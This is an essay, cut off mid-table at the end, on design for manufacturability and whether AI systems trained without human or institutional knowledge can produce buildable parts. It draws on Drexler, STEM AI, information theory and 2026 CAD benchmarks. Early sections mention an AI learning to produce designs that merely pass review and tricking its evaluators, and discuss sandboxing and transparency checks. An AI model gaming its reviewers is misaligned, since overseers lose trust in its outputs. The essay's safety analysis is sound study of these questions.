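# Design for manufacturability and the institutional knowledge in AI-generated designs

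## Engineering-only AI and the problem of buildable designs

Design for manufacturability (DFM) is the practice of shaping a design so that an available process can make it reliably and at acceptable cost. Engineers need it because computer-aided design (CAD) software lets them draw almost any solid, including some that can't be manufactured. Simulation software can show that a part would be strong enough without showing that anyone could make it.

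A designer might draw a small aluminium bracket with a rectangular pocket in it to save weight. The pocket has square inside corners, and a simulation shows that the bracket carries its load with room to spare. But a machine shop cuts pockets with a spinning milling cutter, which leaves rounded inside corners with a radius at least as large as its own. A thinner cutter gets closer to a square corner, but thin cutters bend and snap in deep pockets. The shop could burn the corners out with electrical sparks, if it owns a spark-erosion machine and the customer will pay for the hours. Under design for manufacturability (DFM), the designer would instead round the corners by a few millimetres, which loses no strength and gets the bracket made much sooner.

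Some of what the designer needed there is geometry, because no shop can cut a square corner with a round tool. The rest is facts about one business, such as which cutters it stocks, whether it owns a spark-erosion machine and what it charges per hour. These facts are institutional knowledge, meaning knowledge of how human organisations have arranged things, including who makes what, in which sizes, with which machines and under which rules. Most of this knowledge is contingent, in that it could have been different and nobody could derive it from physics or mathematics. Working engineers pick it up almost without noticing. It becomes a problem for AI safety because some researchers have proposed powerful AI systems that would know engineering and as little as possible about people.

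### Why leave people out

In early 2019 Ramana Kumar, of the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, published an essay called "Thoughts on Human Models". A human model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people think, want or will do. According to MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), the two argued that the field should start to prioritise "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". They reasoned that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one, so they should probably choose early. A system with a mediocre model of people would presumably have the disadvantages of both options.

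What is wrong with a human model? *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of the field from the same period, lists some costs. Testing gets harder, because a system that can predict human judgement can aim for answers that people will approve of, and their approval then stops being evidence that the system works. A bug could do more harm, since a system that contains the concept of suffering might, through an error in its code, end up maximising it. And a very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. The point about testing carries over most directly to design work. A design system that could model its reviewers might learn to produce drawings that pass review, whereas one with no such model has only the engineering to go on. (Garrabrant and another researcher, Rohin Shah, later debated how much safety this buys.)

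A year after the essay, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a similar training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computations, to check that those computations concern nothing outside its sandbox. A model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people.

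*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes several problems with the plan. A model that considers only its sandbox might still create other models that consider the world beyond it. Confinement to technical problems could also badly limit the system's usefulness. And a STEM AI could not help to align later AI systems, because its safety comes from not thinking about people, so it might give the world more powerful technology with no better means of controlling it. However, Hubinger expected that STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, through work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology.

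Protein folding is a convenient example, though, because a protein folds the same way whoever studies it, whereas the best shape for a bracket depends partly on who will cut it. The word "abstract" in the description of STEM AI obscures this difference.

### Drexler's version

The most detailed scheme is older than either. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on molecular nanotechnology, described it in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumed a hard case in which AI systems can already improve AI systems, nobody can see what is going on inside them, people will use them regardless, and no full solution to their risks is ready. To get through that period, he proposed separating the ability to learn from the things learned.

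It starts with an operation that Drexler wrote as Improve(base AI, object AI, metric), in which the base AI rewrites the object AI to score better on the metric. Drexler used small size as the metric instead of the usual intelligence, so an initial AI rewrites itself into the most compact system it can build that still passes tests of general learning ability. The MDL in the title stands for minimum description length, a measure of how short a complete description of something can be. The rewriting removes any material that takes up space and is easy to teach later.

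Vocabulary is the clearest case. A learner needs some general grasp of how languages work, but it does not need a dictionary and could not guess one. Drexler asked whether it would guess Chinese, English or Klingon. He thought a learner would also neither need nor be able to guess most of the content of most academic fields, even chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. The knowledge it would have to keep is in mathematics, logic, statistics and related fields.

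Humans would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner from a narrow curriculum they had audited. Drexler called this control over what information a copy receives "knowledge metering". One copy might become a theorem prover, and another might specialize in the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft. After each task, the operators could restore a specialist to its starting state so that it wouldn't accumulate information across tasks.

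An appendix applies this to engineering. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses with the user what they want. A second module turns the result into a formal description of the task, which Drexler calls "essentially physical". Design generators then propose candidates, and design evaluators test and score them against physical constraints, criteria and performance measures, using a simulation server. When a design is new enough and good enough, a curator adds it to a catalogue that the generators can search in later tasks. Another module translates results back into terms the user can follow and flags requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy.

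The system has no obvious source of knowledge about manufacturing. Its catalogue holds solutions to earlier design problems rather than parts on sale. The evaluators could apply a criterion such as "a three-axis mill can cut every corner", but somebody would have to write it or teach it. In Drexler's terms, a standard bolt is like a word of Chinese, in that both are conventions. An M6 bolt advances one millimetre per turn because people agreed that it should, and a distilled learner could not work that out from mechanics alone.

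So knowledge metering is compatible with buildable designs. The questions are how much institutional knowledge the curriculum must contain and what else a very capable learner could infer from it. Drexler was less confident about the second. He wrote that the limits of inference are sometimes clear, but that with samples of informal knowledge about the world they "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He also noted that tasks in some fields carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the outside world. He did not think the architecture was inherently safe, because people can combine harmless specialists into a dangerous system, and the means-end reasoning used to design a circuit lies on a continuum with strategic planning.

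### The objection

The objection to all of these proposals is that a design optimised to be buildable must reflect the suppliers, standard parts, shop capabilities and regulations of the world in which it will be built, and that removing this knowledge makes the designs unbuildable.

Institutional knowledge affects many parts of the bracket's design. The holes should fit bolts that distributors stock, the thickness should match plate that metal merchants sell, and the corners should suit the workshop's cutters. If the bracket is for an aircraft or a medical device, its material and paperwork must also satisfy a regulator. An AI system without this knowledge might specify plate 5.37 mm thick and bolts 6.4 mm across. That bracket could be made, but someone would have to machine the plate down and make the bolts specially, adding expense to a part that should cost a few pounds.

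"Unbuildable" is therefore too strong a word for much of what the objection covers. No milling cutter can make the square corner, while the odd bolt only makes the bracket far too expensive. Either problem can rule out a design commercially, but a system could learn about the corner from the geometry of cutting, and about the bolt only from people or their records.

The argument also does not yet show that the *model* must contain institutional knowledge. It is hard to deny that buildable designs contain it, and one can state this formally by saying that the best design depends on who will build it. But a customer could write the bolt size into the request, a separate program could check each design and reject the bad ones, or the designer could leave so much margin that nearly any shop could build it. Even if the model does need a list of bolt sizes, such a list is far from the model of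 human minds that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. The question of how far is Drexler's inference problem again, and experiments will have to settle whether developers could filter such material out of training data.

### AI design systems in late 2026

Current AI systems are still unreliable designers. Three benchmarks from 2026 measured this, but stronger models have since overtaken the ones they tested, so the scores are more of a lower bound than a measure of current ability.

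The easiest design task to set an AI system is copying an existing object. *CADBENCH* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on this task, using 18,000 objects presented as three-dimensional meshes or as images. The systems had to write a CAD program that would rebuild each object. The main score measures the overlap between the rebuilt solid and the original, where 1 is a perfect match. CADFit, a specialised system working from clean meshes, scored 0.859. General models working from a single image did far worse, with 0.412 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.382 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.158 for GPT-5.4. This comparison favours CADFit, because a mesh shows every side of an object and a single image does not. CAD-Coder, a specialised system that also works from a single image, scored 0.354. Specialised systems could also be brittle. CADEvolve's score fell from 0.707 to 0.130 when the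 researchers added noise to the meshes, while the general models' scores changed comparatively little from one style of image to another.

Copying an existing part is a weak test of the objection. The original designer already chose the hole sizes and wall thickness, and a system can reproduce those choices without understanding the reasons for them.

*CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) came closer to testing DFM. For each of 300 parts, eight general models received an engineering brief, reference views and a list of requirements. The program each model wrote had to run and produce a valid solid, which then had to have the right dimensions and features and meet whichever of three manufacturing rules applied: walls at least 1.0 mm thick, holes at least 2.0 mm across, and no hole deeper than eight times its diameter. In a separate task, the models edited an existing part.

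| Model | Valid solid | Also meets engineering and DFM checks | Successful edit of an existing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.7% | 30.0% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 28.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.3% | 24.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 22.0% | 70.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 47.3% | 13.3% | 59.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 12.7% | 60.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 29.3% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
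| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.3% | 5.0% | 61.7% |

Of 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 58.1% of those broke at least one engineering or DFM requirement. That figure counts both wrong dimensions and features that are hard to make, so the share due to manufacturing alone is unclear. The three manufacturing rules are also very loose. Singh and colleagues call them "general geometry screens, not manufacturing certification", and the bracket with the unreachable corner could pass all of them. The much better results on editing fit the same pattern as copying, since the model starts from a part for which someone else has already made most of the decisions.

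The hardest of the three tests has no reference shape to match. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 engineering briefs and checked the resulting designs by finite element analysis, which divides a shape into many small pieces and calculates stress, deflection, vibration and buckling. They ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two agents that write and execute code, with four models at two effort settings each. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement, and one did after one round of feedback from the simulation.

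Repeated attempts helped more than extra reasoning within a single attempt. The agent, using GPT-5.5, fully satisfied 9 of the 50 briefs when it had up to ten attempts, a planning stage, rendered views of each design and progressively more detailed failure reports. The average share of requirements met rose from 38.8% after two attempts to 60.5%, and each brief took 68 minutes. Before they passed, three of the nine successful designs already had mostly correct physics and were failing because labels and mass data were missing, so counting only fully satisfied briefs somewhat understates the quality of the engineering.

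One of the briefs asks for an off-road vehicle frame in steel tubing 25.4 mm across with a 3.05 mm wall. The first number is exactly one inch, and it is there because manufacturers make and sell tube in that size. No load calculation would favour it over 25 mm or 26 mm. Son and colleagues drew their briefs from supplier datasheets, industrial catalogues, engineering standards and similar sources, and wrote the numerical limits into each brief. The agent did not have to know the stock size, because the customer had supplied it.

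Codex and Claude Code very likely already know about manufacturing, because they run on general models trained on web text that includes parts catalogues and machinists' advice. Even the specialised CAD-Coder is a fine-tuned language model. The engineering-only system is still a proposal, and neither of the benchmarks with engineering requirements included a model trained without such text.

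## When a buildable design has to depend on who will build it

Without an engineering-only system to test, the objection has to stand or fall as an argument for now. Writing it out takes two symbols. P stands for physics, meaning everything about materials, loads and cutting that holds in any workshop. S stands for the supplier state, meaning the machines, tools, stock, prices and lead times that the makers of a design have at a given time. The buildable set B(P, S) contains every design that meets the requirements and that makers in state S can produce. The argument then goes:

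1. Whether a design is buildable depends on S as well as on P.
2. For some supplier states, the buildable sets have no design in common.
3. The designer succeeds in each of those states.
4. Therefore the designer produces different designs for different states.

The conclusion follows by elementary logic. If the same part worked for two suppliers, it would belong to both buildable sets, but the sets have no parts in common. Knowing more physics would not help the designer, because P is the same in every workshop. People can dispute whether real buildable sets are completely separate, and how much the conclusion implies about the designer.

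### Two suppliers of plate

Suppose a plate must be at least 5.2 mm thick to carry its load. The customer wants the lightest plate that will do and won't pay to have a thicker one machined down. One supplier stocks plate in 4, 5, 6 and 8 mm. Another stocks 3/16, 1/4 and 5/16 inch, which are 4.76, 6.35 and 7.94 mm. The lightest choice is 6 mm from the first supplier and 6.35 mm from the second, which are 15% and 22% thicker than the load requires.

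Physics determined only the 5.2. To draw the right plate every time instead of guessing, a designer also needs one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

But the designer also needs the two stock lists, because the bit only selects between them. The standard mathematics counts the bit but not the lists.

### Counting the bits

Real designers face more than two suppliers and sometimes fail. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, covers that case. Statisticians mostly use it to prove that no method can estimate a quantity well from too little data. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes the usual method, which is to imagine picking one of M possibilities at random and running the estimation procedure. If the estimate is good enough, it reveals which possibility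 was picked. A finished design can serve as the estimate.

Suppose there are M equally likely supplier states with disjoint buildable sets, so that each drawing can be built in at most one state. A fraction e of the time, the designer produces a drawing that can't be built in the state it was meant for. An inspector who knows all M sets can guess the intended state by finding the set that contains the drawing. This guess is right whenever the designer succeeds, so the inspector is wrong at most a fraction e of the time.

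How unsure could the inspector still be? Scarlett and Cevher suggest asking first whether the guess is right. The answer is worth at most h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty in a coin that lands one way with probability e. If the guess is wrong, M − 1 suppliers remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) further bits, but this happens only a fraction e of the time. The inspector began with log₂ M bits of uncertainty. Subtracting what may remain gives the information about S that the design D must carry:

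I(S; D) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

For sixteen suppliers and a 10% failure rate, the bound is 4 − 0.47 − 0.39, or about 3.1 bits. A designer who always draws for the same supplier fails fifteen times in sixteen, and at that failure rate the bound correctly falls to zero. The bound cannot be raised without further assumptions. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) gives the exact maximum of the remaining uncertainty, which a designer would reach by spreading its mistakes evenly over the other fifteen suppliers.

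The three-bit bound counts only how much the design reveals about which supplier will build it. It leaves out what the designer had to know about what each supplier can do, which for sixteen suppliers means sixteen stock lists. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much manufacturing knowledge a design system contains, and will usually be far too low. Three bits is less than the 4.7 carried by a random letter of the alphabet, and even a designer who never failed across a million supplier states would need to show only about 20 bits.

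By the data processing inequality, a companion result, no computation on data can increase the information the data hold about S. The 3.1 bits must therefore have reached the designer from some source, whether training data, the customer's request or a checker's verdicts. The inequality applies to all of these together and cannot be used to tell which of them supplied the bits.

### Where the argument can fail

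The premise that the buildable sets are disjoint is the easiest to attack. In the plate example, the 8 mm and 5/16 inch plates differ by only 0.06 mm. At nominal stock sizes, both suppliers could meet a drawing that accepted anything from 7.9 to 8.1 mm, though the plate would weigh a quarter to a third more than the lightest one each supplier could offer. Both could meet a drawing that accepted 6.0 to 6.4 mm at no extra weight, provided nothing else in the assembly depended on the exact thickness. Chip designers sometimes do something similar on a larger scale, using vendor-neutral rules loose enough for several factories.

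Overlap reduces the bound quickly. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) includes a version of Fano's inequality that allows a list of up to N guesses instead of one. If up to N of the sixteen suppliers could build any given design, the minimum information is as follows.

| Suppliers able to build each design | Minimum bits if the designer never fails | Minimum bits at a 10% failure rate |
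|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

How many designs two real workshops can both build is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much extra weight or cost the customer will accept. If cost didn't matter, almost any two workshops would have some designs in common, since a metric workshop could always mill an 8 mm plate down to 6.35 mm.

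Another reply accepts that the design must vary with S but has the customer supply S in the request, as happened with the one-inch steel tube in Son and colleagues' briefs. Supplying S this way is also getting easier. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter on how AI may shift decisions from local managers to headquarters, notes that models can take in hundreds to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up facts in outside databases. A merchant's stock list would take up one page. With that list in the request, the trained model would need to be able to use it but would not need to know any facts about suppliers.

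That fits Drexler's scheme well, because the list disappears when the operators reset a specialist after its task. But during the task, the system can draw inferences from the list. Supplying S at run time therefore defends better against knowledge that builds up over many tasks than against a very capable system that can infer a lot from one page.

Someone other than the designer could also adapt the design to each supplier. The drawing might specify "at least 5.2 mm, lightest plate in stock" and let the workshop's buyer choose the plate. The designer then produces the same drawing for every supplier, and only the finished plates differ. This works for one thickness, but in a real assembly a thicker plate may need longer bolts, and longer bolts may hit the part behind. As such changes add up, the person adapting the design ends up doing much of the design work.

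Finally, the fabricator might be so general that S hardly matters. If every workshop had a machine that could make nearly any shape from the same raw material, all the workshops could build almost the same set of designs. 3D printers come close to this for some parts.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Suppose none of these replies works in some case, and the designs really do vary with the supplier. The design system could then be said to encode human institutions, but "encode" could mean at least three things here, and some are far more worrying than others.

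Institutional knowledge in a design could mean a *trace* in the drawing. A plate dimensioned at 6.35 mm was probably meant for a supplier who works in inches, and a reader can infer this whether or not the designer knew it. It could also mean *parameters* in the model that training has adjusted to favour 6.35 over 6.3. Or it could mean a *model of the institution* that the system can use to work out how the supplier would respond to a late payment, a very large order or a forged one.

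Fano's inequality proves only that the designs carry information about the supplier. If a program draws plates of random thickness, and a clerk keeps only the drawings of the lightest plate the local merchant can supply, those drawings carry all the information about the merchant that the bound requires, even though the program contains none. The bound holds however the statistical relation between suppliers and designs comes about.

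If an AI's design suits a supplier that the request does not mention, no checker or clerk filters the output, and nobody adapts the drawing afterwards, then the AI must have the relevant information stored in its parameters. Even then, that information might be only a tendency to choose certain numbers.

A system can regulate something well without having a model it can reason with. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Their own theorem covers every successful regulator, but concludes only that an observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as signals come in. Those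 beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator. In this sense a thermostat has beliefs about a room, and a program that switches between 6 and 6.35 mm has beliefs about metal merchants, but neither could use those beliefs to plan.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved something much closer to what would support the objection. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to it, and receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. If the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its choices alone determine a world model. For a transition with probability p, the model's error is at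 most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With p at one half, a perfect agent and goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1.

The proof uses either-or goals. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or go and find an engineer. Its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices determine the probabilities. A robot that always chooses well has learned, among other things, how easy it is to find an engineer in that building, which is a fact about the organisation.

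The theorem does not transfer easily to a design system, however. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no world model, and a system that turns one brief into one drawing looks more like that agent than like the robot. The theorem would apply more readily to an agent that orders parts, waits for them and redesigns around late deliveries. Even then, it guarantees only a model of the environment that the agent's goals concern. If those goals all lie inside a CAD program and a simulator, the model is of the program and the simulator. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly see and to agents that act partly at random,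 although the models extracted from random agents are less accurate.

Whether a system should have a model of the institution depends on the system's job, and the need for buildable drawings is not a sufficient reason to include one.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The discussion so far has assumed that S can be written as a list. There are good reasons to doubt this. If nobody can write S down, a customer can't include it in a request, which makes the objection stronger.

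One reason comes from an argument against central economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that is not fully employed and a surplus stock to draw on when supplies fail, both of which are entries in S. Hayek thought such knowledge could not enter into statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. For example, a merchant's catalogue lists 6 mm plate, but not that the last batch is slightly bowed or that the big milling machine is free until Thursday.

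On this view, a designer cut off from the workshop will always miss some of the best designs, however long its stock list. But the same essay contains a good reply, which is that prices condense a huge number of facts about other people into one figure. Hayek pointed out that people who use tin don't need to know why or where it has become scarce, because they will use less once they know it costs more. Likewise, a buyer does not need to know why "more screws of one size than of another are wanted". A designer could also work from prices without knowing about the people behind them. Where prices are not enough, Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", which here means letting the workshop adapt the drawing.

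The reply works better for standard goods such as plate and screws, which have posted prices, than for a new part such as the bracket, which has no price until someone quotes for it. A designer comparing a thousand variants would need a thousand quotes or a way to predict them.

The other reason concerns skill. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used the example of cyclists, who can keep their balance without being able to explain how. The rule is that, for a given angle of lean, the curvature of each turn should vary inversely with the square of the speed, but Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, notes that this hardly helps a person on a bicycle. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes Polanyi's view that even cloth and steel production involve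 "unspecifiable know-how", without which efficiency and quality would suffer.

Tsoukas argues that people can display tacit knowledge in what they do but cannot convert it into a document. He rejects the view, common among management writers, that it is explicit knowledge nobody has written down yet. Even a very detailed map "cannot read itself", and needs a skilled reader to connect it with the landscape. An engineering drawing also needs a skilled reader.

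But a drawing that needs a skilled reader does not have to contain the reader's skill. Polanyi himself observed that a teacher's instructions leave a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by intelligent effort. A drawing leaves a similar gap for the machinist. The designer needs to know that the workshop can place a hole to within 0.02 mm, but does not need to know how the machinist does it. That tolerance can be written in one line, even if the machinist's method is too complex to write down in full. This reply is weaker for designs at the edge of what a workshop can do, where nobody can state the limit in advance and the machinist's opinion of the drawing may be the best evidence available.

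Brynjolfsson and Hitzig challenge the premise Hayek and Polanyi share. They argue that AI systems can now extract know-how its owners could never have written down, by learning from transcripts, eye-tracking and machine records of experts at work. Some local knowledge could be codified long before that. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system run from its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples.

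If they are right, a design system could learn what workshops can do without anyone having to write it down. That would help it produce buildable designs, but it would also make the knowledge harder to restrict, because developers could not keep it out merely by removing the documents that state it. It is less clear how far the argument applies to manufacturing, since their case studies come mainly from retail. A machinist working on an unfamiliar part needs dexterity and the ability to handle a rare situation with little data. They accept that people still have the advantage in both, although they expect it to shrink.

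## Physical limits and shop-specific rules

Most of the rules designers work from, such as "give inside corners a radius of at least 3 mm", combine a fact about cutting metal with a fact about the tools a particular shop has. Designers therefore rarely encounter physics (P) and supplier state (S) separately.

A milling cutter has to reach the metal it removes, so no workshop can mill a sealed hollow inside a solid block. This is a physical limit, a constraint that applies to every shop using the process, whatever its equipment. The rounded inside corner is also a physical limit, but the 3 mm radius is a configuration-dependent rule, which holds only for a particular set of machines, tools and settings. A shop with a 2 mm diameter cutter can mill a 1 mm radius, at least in a shallow pocket.

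Pocket depth matters because deeper pockets need longer cutters, which bend more under sideways load. In standard beam theory, the tip moves by FL³/(3EI), where F is the force, L is the length sticking out, E is the stiffness of the tool's material and I is proportional to the fourth power of the diameter. Doubling the length makes the tip move eight times as far. This formula holds in every workshop, but it doesn't set a maximum pocket depth. Somebody has to decide how much bending is acceptable, based on the accuracy the customer wants and how slowly the shop is willing to cut.

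Published limits on cutting depth vary a lot. Dassault Systèmes' *CNC Milling Finishing and Design Guidelines* limits the depth of a cut to 5 times the cutter's diameter in steel, 10 times in aluminium and 15 times in plastics. Hubs' *How to design parts for CNC machining*, a guide from an online platform that places orders with machine shops, allows up to 30 times the diameter with special tools. Five Flute's *CNC machining DFM design guidelines for milled parts* calls most published depth limits "arbitrary guidelines", though useful ones, and points to workarounds such as extra-long cutters.

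### How deep is too deep?

Drilling has the same problem in a simpler form. A hole 5 mm across and 30 mm deep has a depth-to-diameter ratio of 6, which anyone can calculate from the drawing alone. *BenDFM* (Ballegeer and Benoit, 2026) points out that the ratio is purely geometric until someone sets a threshold for it. Choosing that threshold requires an assumption about tools.

*Learning Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN* (2016), an early attempt to teach a neural network about drilled holes, set the threshold at a depth of 5 times the hole's diameter. Singh and colleagues used 8 times in their benchmark. Hubs gives three figures, for recommended, typical and feasible depths. Protolabs' *6 Ways to Optimise Part Design for CNC Machining* warns of difficulty beyond 6 times the diameter, because Protolabs usually cuts holes with a milling cutter instead of a drill. One cutter can make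 holes of many sizes as well as slots and pockets, but it is shorter than a drill and can't reach as deep.

| Source of the threshold | Maximum depth ÷ diameter | Verdict on the 5 × 30 mm hole |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs, recommended | 4 | Too deep |
| *Learning Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN* | 5 | Too deep |
| Protolabs | 6 | At the limit |
| Singh and colleagues | 8 | Acceptable |
| Hubs, typical | 10 | Acceptable |
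| Hubs, feasible with special drills | 40 | Acceptable |

That hole comes from a test part in Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles*. The three engineers trained a neural network to judge holes and pockets from their dimensions, then gave it a block containing several typical beginner's mistakes. The network rejected the block four times, and they fixed one fault after each rejection:

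- The pocket had sharp inside corners. Spark erosion could have made them.
- With 2.5 mm corners, the pocket was too deep for an ordinary 5 mm cutter. A special one might have reached.
- One wall was only 1 mm thick. Deylami and colleagues had this version made, and it came out badly distorted.
- The hole was 30 mm deep. They call drilling it "technically possible" but contrary to recommended practice, and the network accepted the part once they had reduced the depth to 20 mm.

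The network labeled all four faults "non-manufacturable", although a different supplier could have solved the problem with the hole or the corners. A thin wall would flex under the cutter in any shop.

The 1 mm wall would also have passed the wall-thickness rule in Singh and colleagues' benchmark. A wall's stiffness depends on its height as well as its thickness, but that rule covers only thickness. Protolabs gives a minimum feature thickness of 0.5 mm and a maximum depth of 51 mm, and warns that customers can't necessarily combine the two in a ribbed heatsink. Simple rules can therefore leave out physics as well as add assumptions about tools.

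### Sorting the rules

Ballegeer and Benoit, of Ghent University, found that researchers were using "manufacturable" to mean several different things. One dataset labeled undercuts, which are recesses hidden beneath an overhang, as impossible to mill. That is true for the three-axis machine its makers assumed, but a five-axis machine can tilt the part or the cutter to reach them. The dataset also labeled sealed voids as impossible, which is true for every milling machine. A network trained on these labels can't learn from them which ones would change in another factory.

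One proposal classifies each measure by whether it depends on a particular manufacturing set-up, and by whether it concerns feasibility (whether a shop can make the part) or complexity (how much effort the part takes).

| | Independent of the set-up | Dependent on the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility** | Sealed void in a milled part; sheet-metal part whose flat pattern overlaps itself | Hole deeper than a set multiple of its diameter; part that hits the bending tools |
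| **Complexity** | Depth-to-diameter ratio; area of sheet needed | Machining time; cost; number of times the operator must flip the part |

"Independent" here means independent within one process. A shop cannot cut an overlapping flat pattern from a single sheet, but it could cut two pieces and weld them.

Ballegeer and Benoit expect a model trained on set-up-independent feasibility to work in any factory but catch only severe mistakes. Set-up-dependent measures are more useful to the factory they came from but may mislead another. They also suggest converting between the two by collecting verdicts from many factories and recording the share that could make each part. That share is close to the quantity used in the previous section's information bound, which is how many suppliers can build a given design.

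### Learning one shop's tools from its failures

Sheet bending illustrates both kinds of feasibility. A worker lays a flat sheet across a die, a block with a channel in it, and a punch pushes the sheet into the channel. If the finished part would overlap itself when unfolded, nobody can cut it from one sheet. A part that unfolds without overlap can still be impossible to make in a particular shop, because a flange from one bend may hit the shop's punch or die during another, though a slimmer punch might avoid the collision.

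Ballegeer and Benoit generated 20,000 bent parts by computer because companies rarely keep records of designs that failed. They simulated each bend in steps of 5 degrees, with the punch and die in three positions along the bend line, and recorded a collision only if none of the positions worked. They used the same tools for every part, a punch 10 mm thick and a die with a 40 mm opening. They also simulated the bends only in the order the program had added them, so some parts that failed might be makeable in a different order.

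They then trained two neural networks to predict the results from the finished shape alone. The better one, UV-Net, represents a part as a set of surfaces joined at their edges. It was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad part as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. UV-Net scored 0.896 for predicting overlapping flat patterns and 0.840 for predicting tool collisions.

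The comparison suggests but does not establish that shop-specific rules are harder to learn than physical limits, because the two tests used different parts. The overlap test used 6,000 parts with 7 to 10 bends, and the collision test used 14,000 parts with 2 to 8 bends. The choice of network also matters. In *CAD-feature enhanced machine learning for manufacturing effort estimation on sheet metal bending*, Ballegeer, Van Camp and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy on collisions from 75.2% to 81.3%, close to UV-Net's 81.8% on overlaps, with a different network and automatic labelling of bends, flanges and holes.

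The two complexity tests are easier to compare, because both used the 14,000-part set. UV-Net's average error was 5.9% for the area of sheet needed and 35.5% for the number of times an operator would have to flip the part. But the number of flips depends on the order of the bends, which the network was never given, so the larger error may be due more to missing information than to any difficulty in learning about workshops.

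The collision result bears more on the objection to engineering-only AI than the gap does. UV-Net learned something about the width of the die and the thickness of the punch from finished shapes and pass-or-fail labels alone. A developer who removed every tool catalogue from the training data but left in one factory's pass-or-fail labels would therefore still be teaching the model about that factory. However, UV-Net learned only the approximate shape of the punch and die, and because the experiment used one set of tools, it cannot show whether the network would adapt to another shop.

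### The K in the bending formula

A part can clear the tools and still come out the wrong size. Bending stretches the outside of a sheet and squeezes the inside, and somewhere between them is a layer, the neutral axis, that keeps its original length. The length of this layer around the bend is the bend allowance, which the designer needs in order to draw the flat pattern:

BA = (π/180) × θ × (r + K × t)

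Here θ is the bend angle in degrees, r is the inside radius and t is the sheet thickness. K is the distance from the inside surface to the neutral axis, as a fraction of t.

For a 90-degree bend with a 3 mm radius in 3 mm sheet, the allowance is 1.571 × 3.99, or 6.27 mm, if K is 0.33, and 1.571 × 4.32, or 6.79 mm, if K is 0.44. A designer who assumes 0.33 when the shop's value is 0.44 will make the flat pattern about half a millimetre too short at every bend. Over four bends the error is about 2 mm, enough to stop a bolt going through holes that should line up.

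Benson (2018) explains in *Analyzing the k-factor in sheet metal bending* that K never exceeds 0.5 in practice because the neutral axis starts in the middle of the sheet and moves inwards. Its final position depends partly on the metal's hardness, its thickness relative to the bend radius and the direction in which the mill rolled it, and partly on how the shop bends it. The punch pushes the sheet only partway into the die in air bending, but forces it against the die's sides in bottoming.

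A generic table in METU's *Sheet Metal Work*, teaching material from Middle East Technical University, makes it possible to divide up the 2 mm. For tight bends like this one, it gives these values of K:

| | Soft material | Medium material |
|---|---|---|
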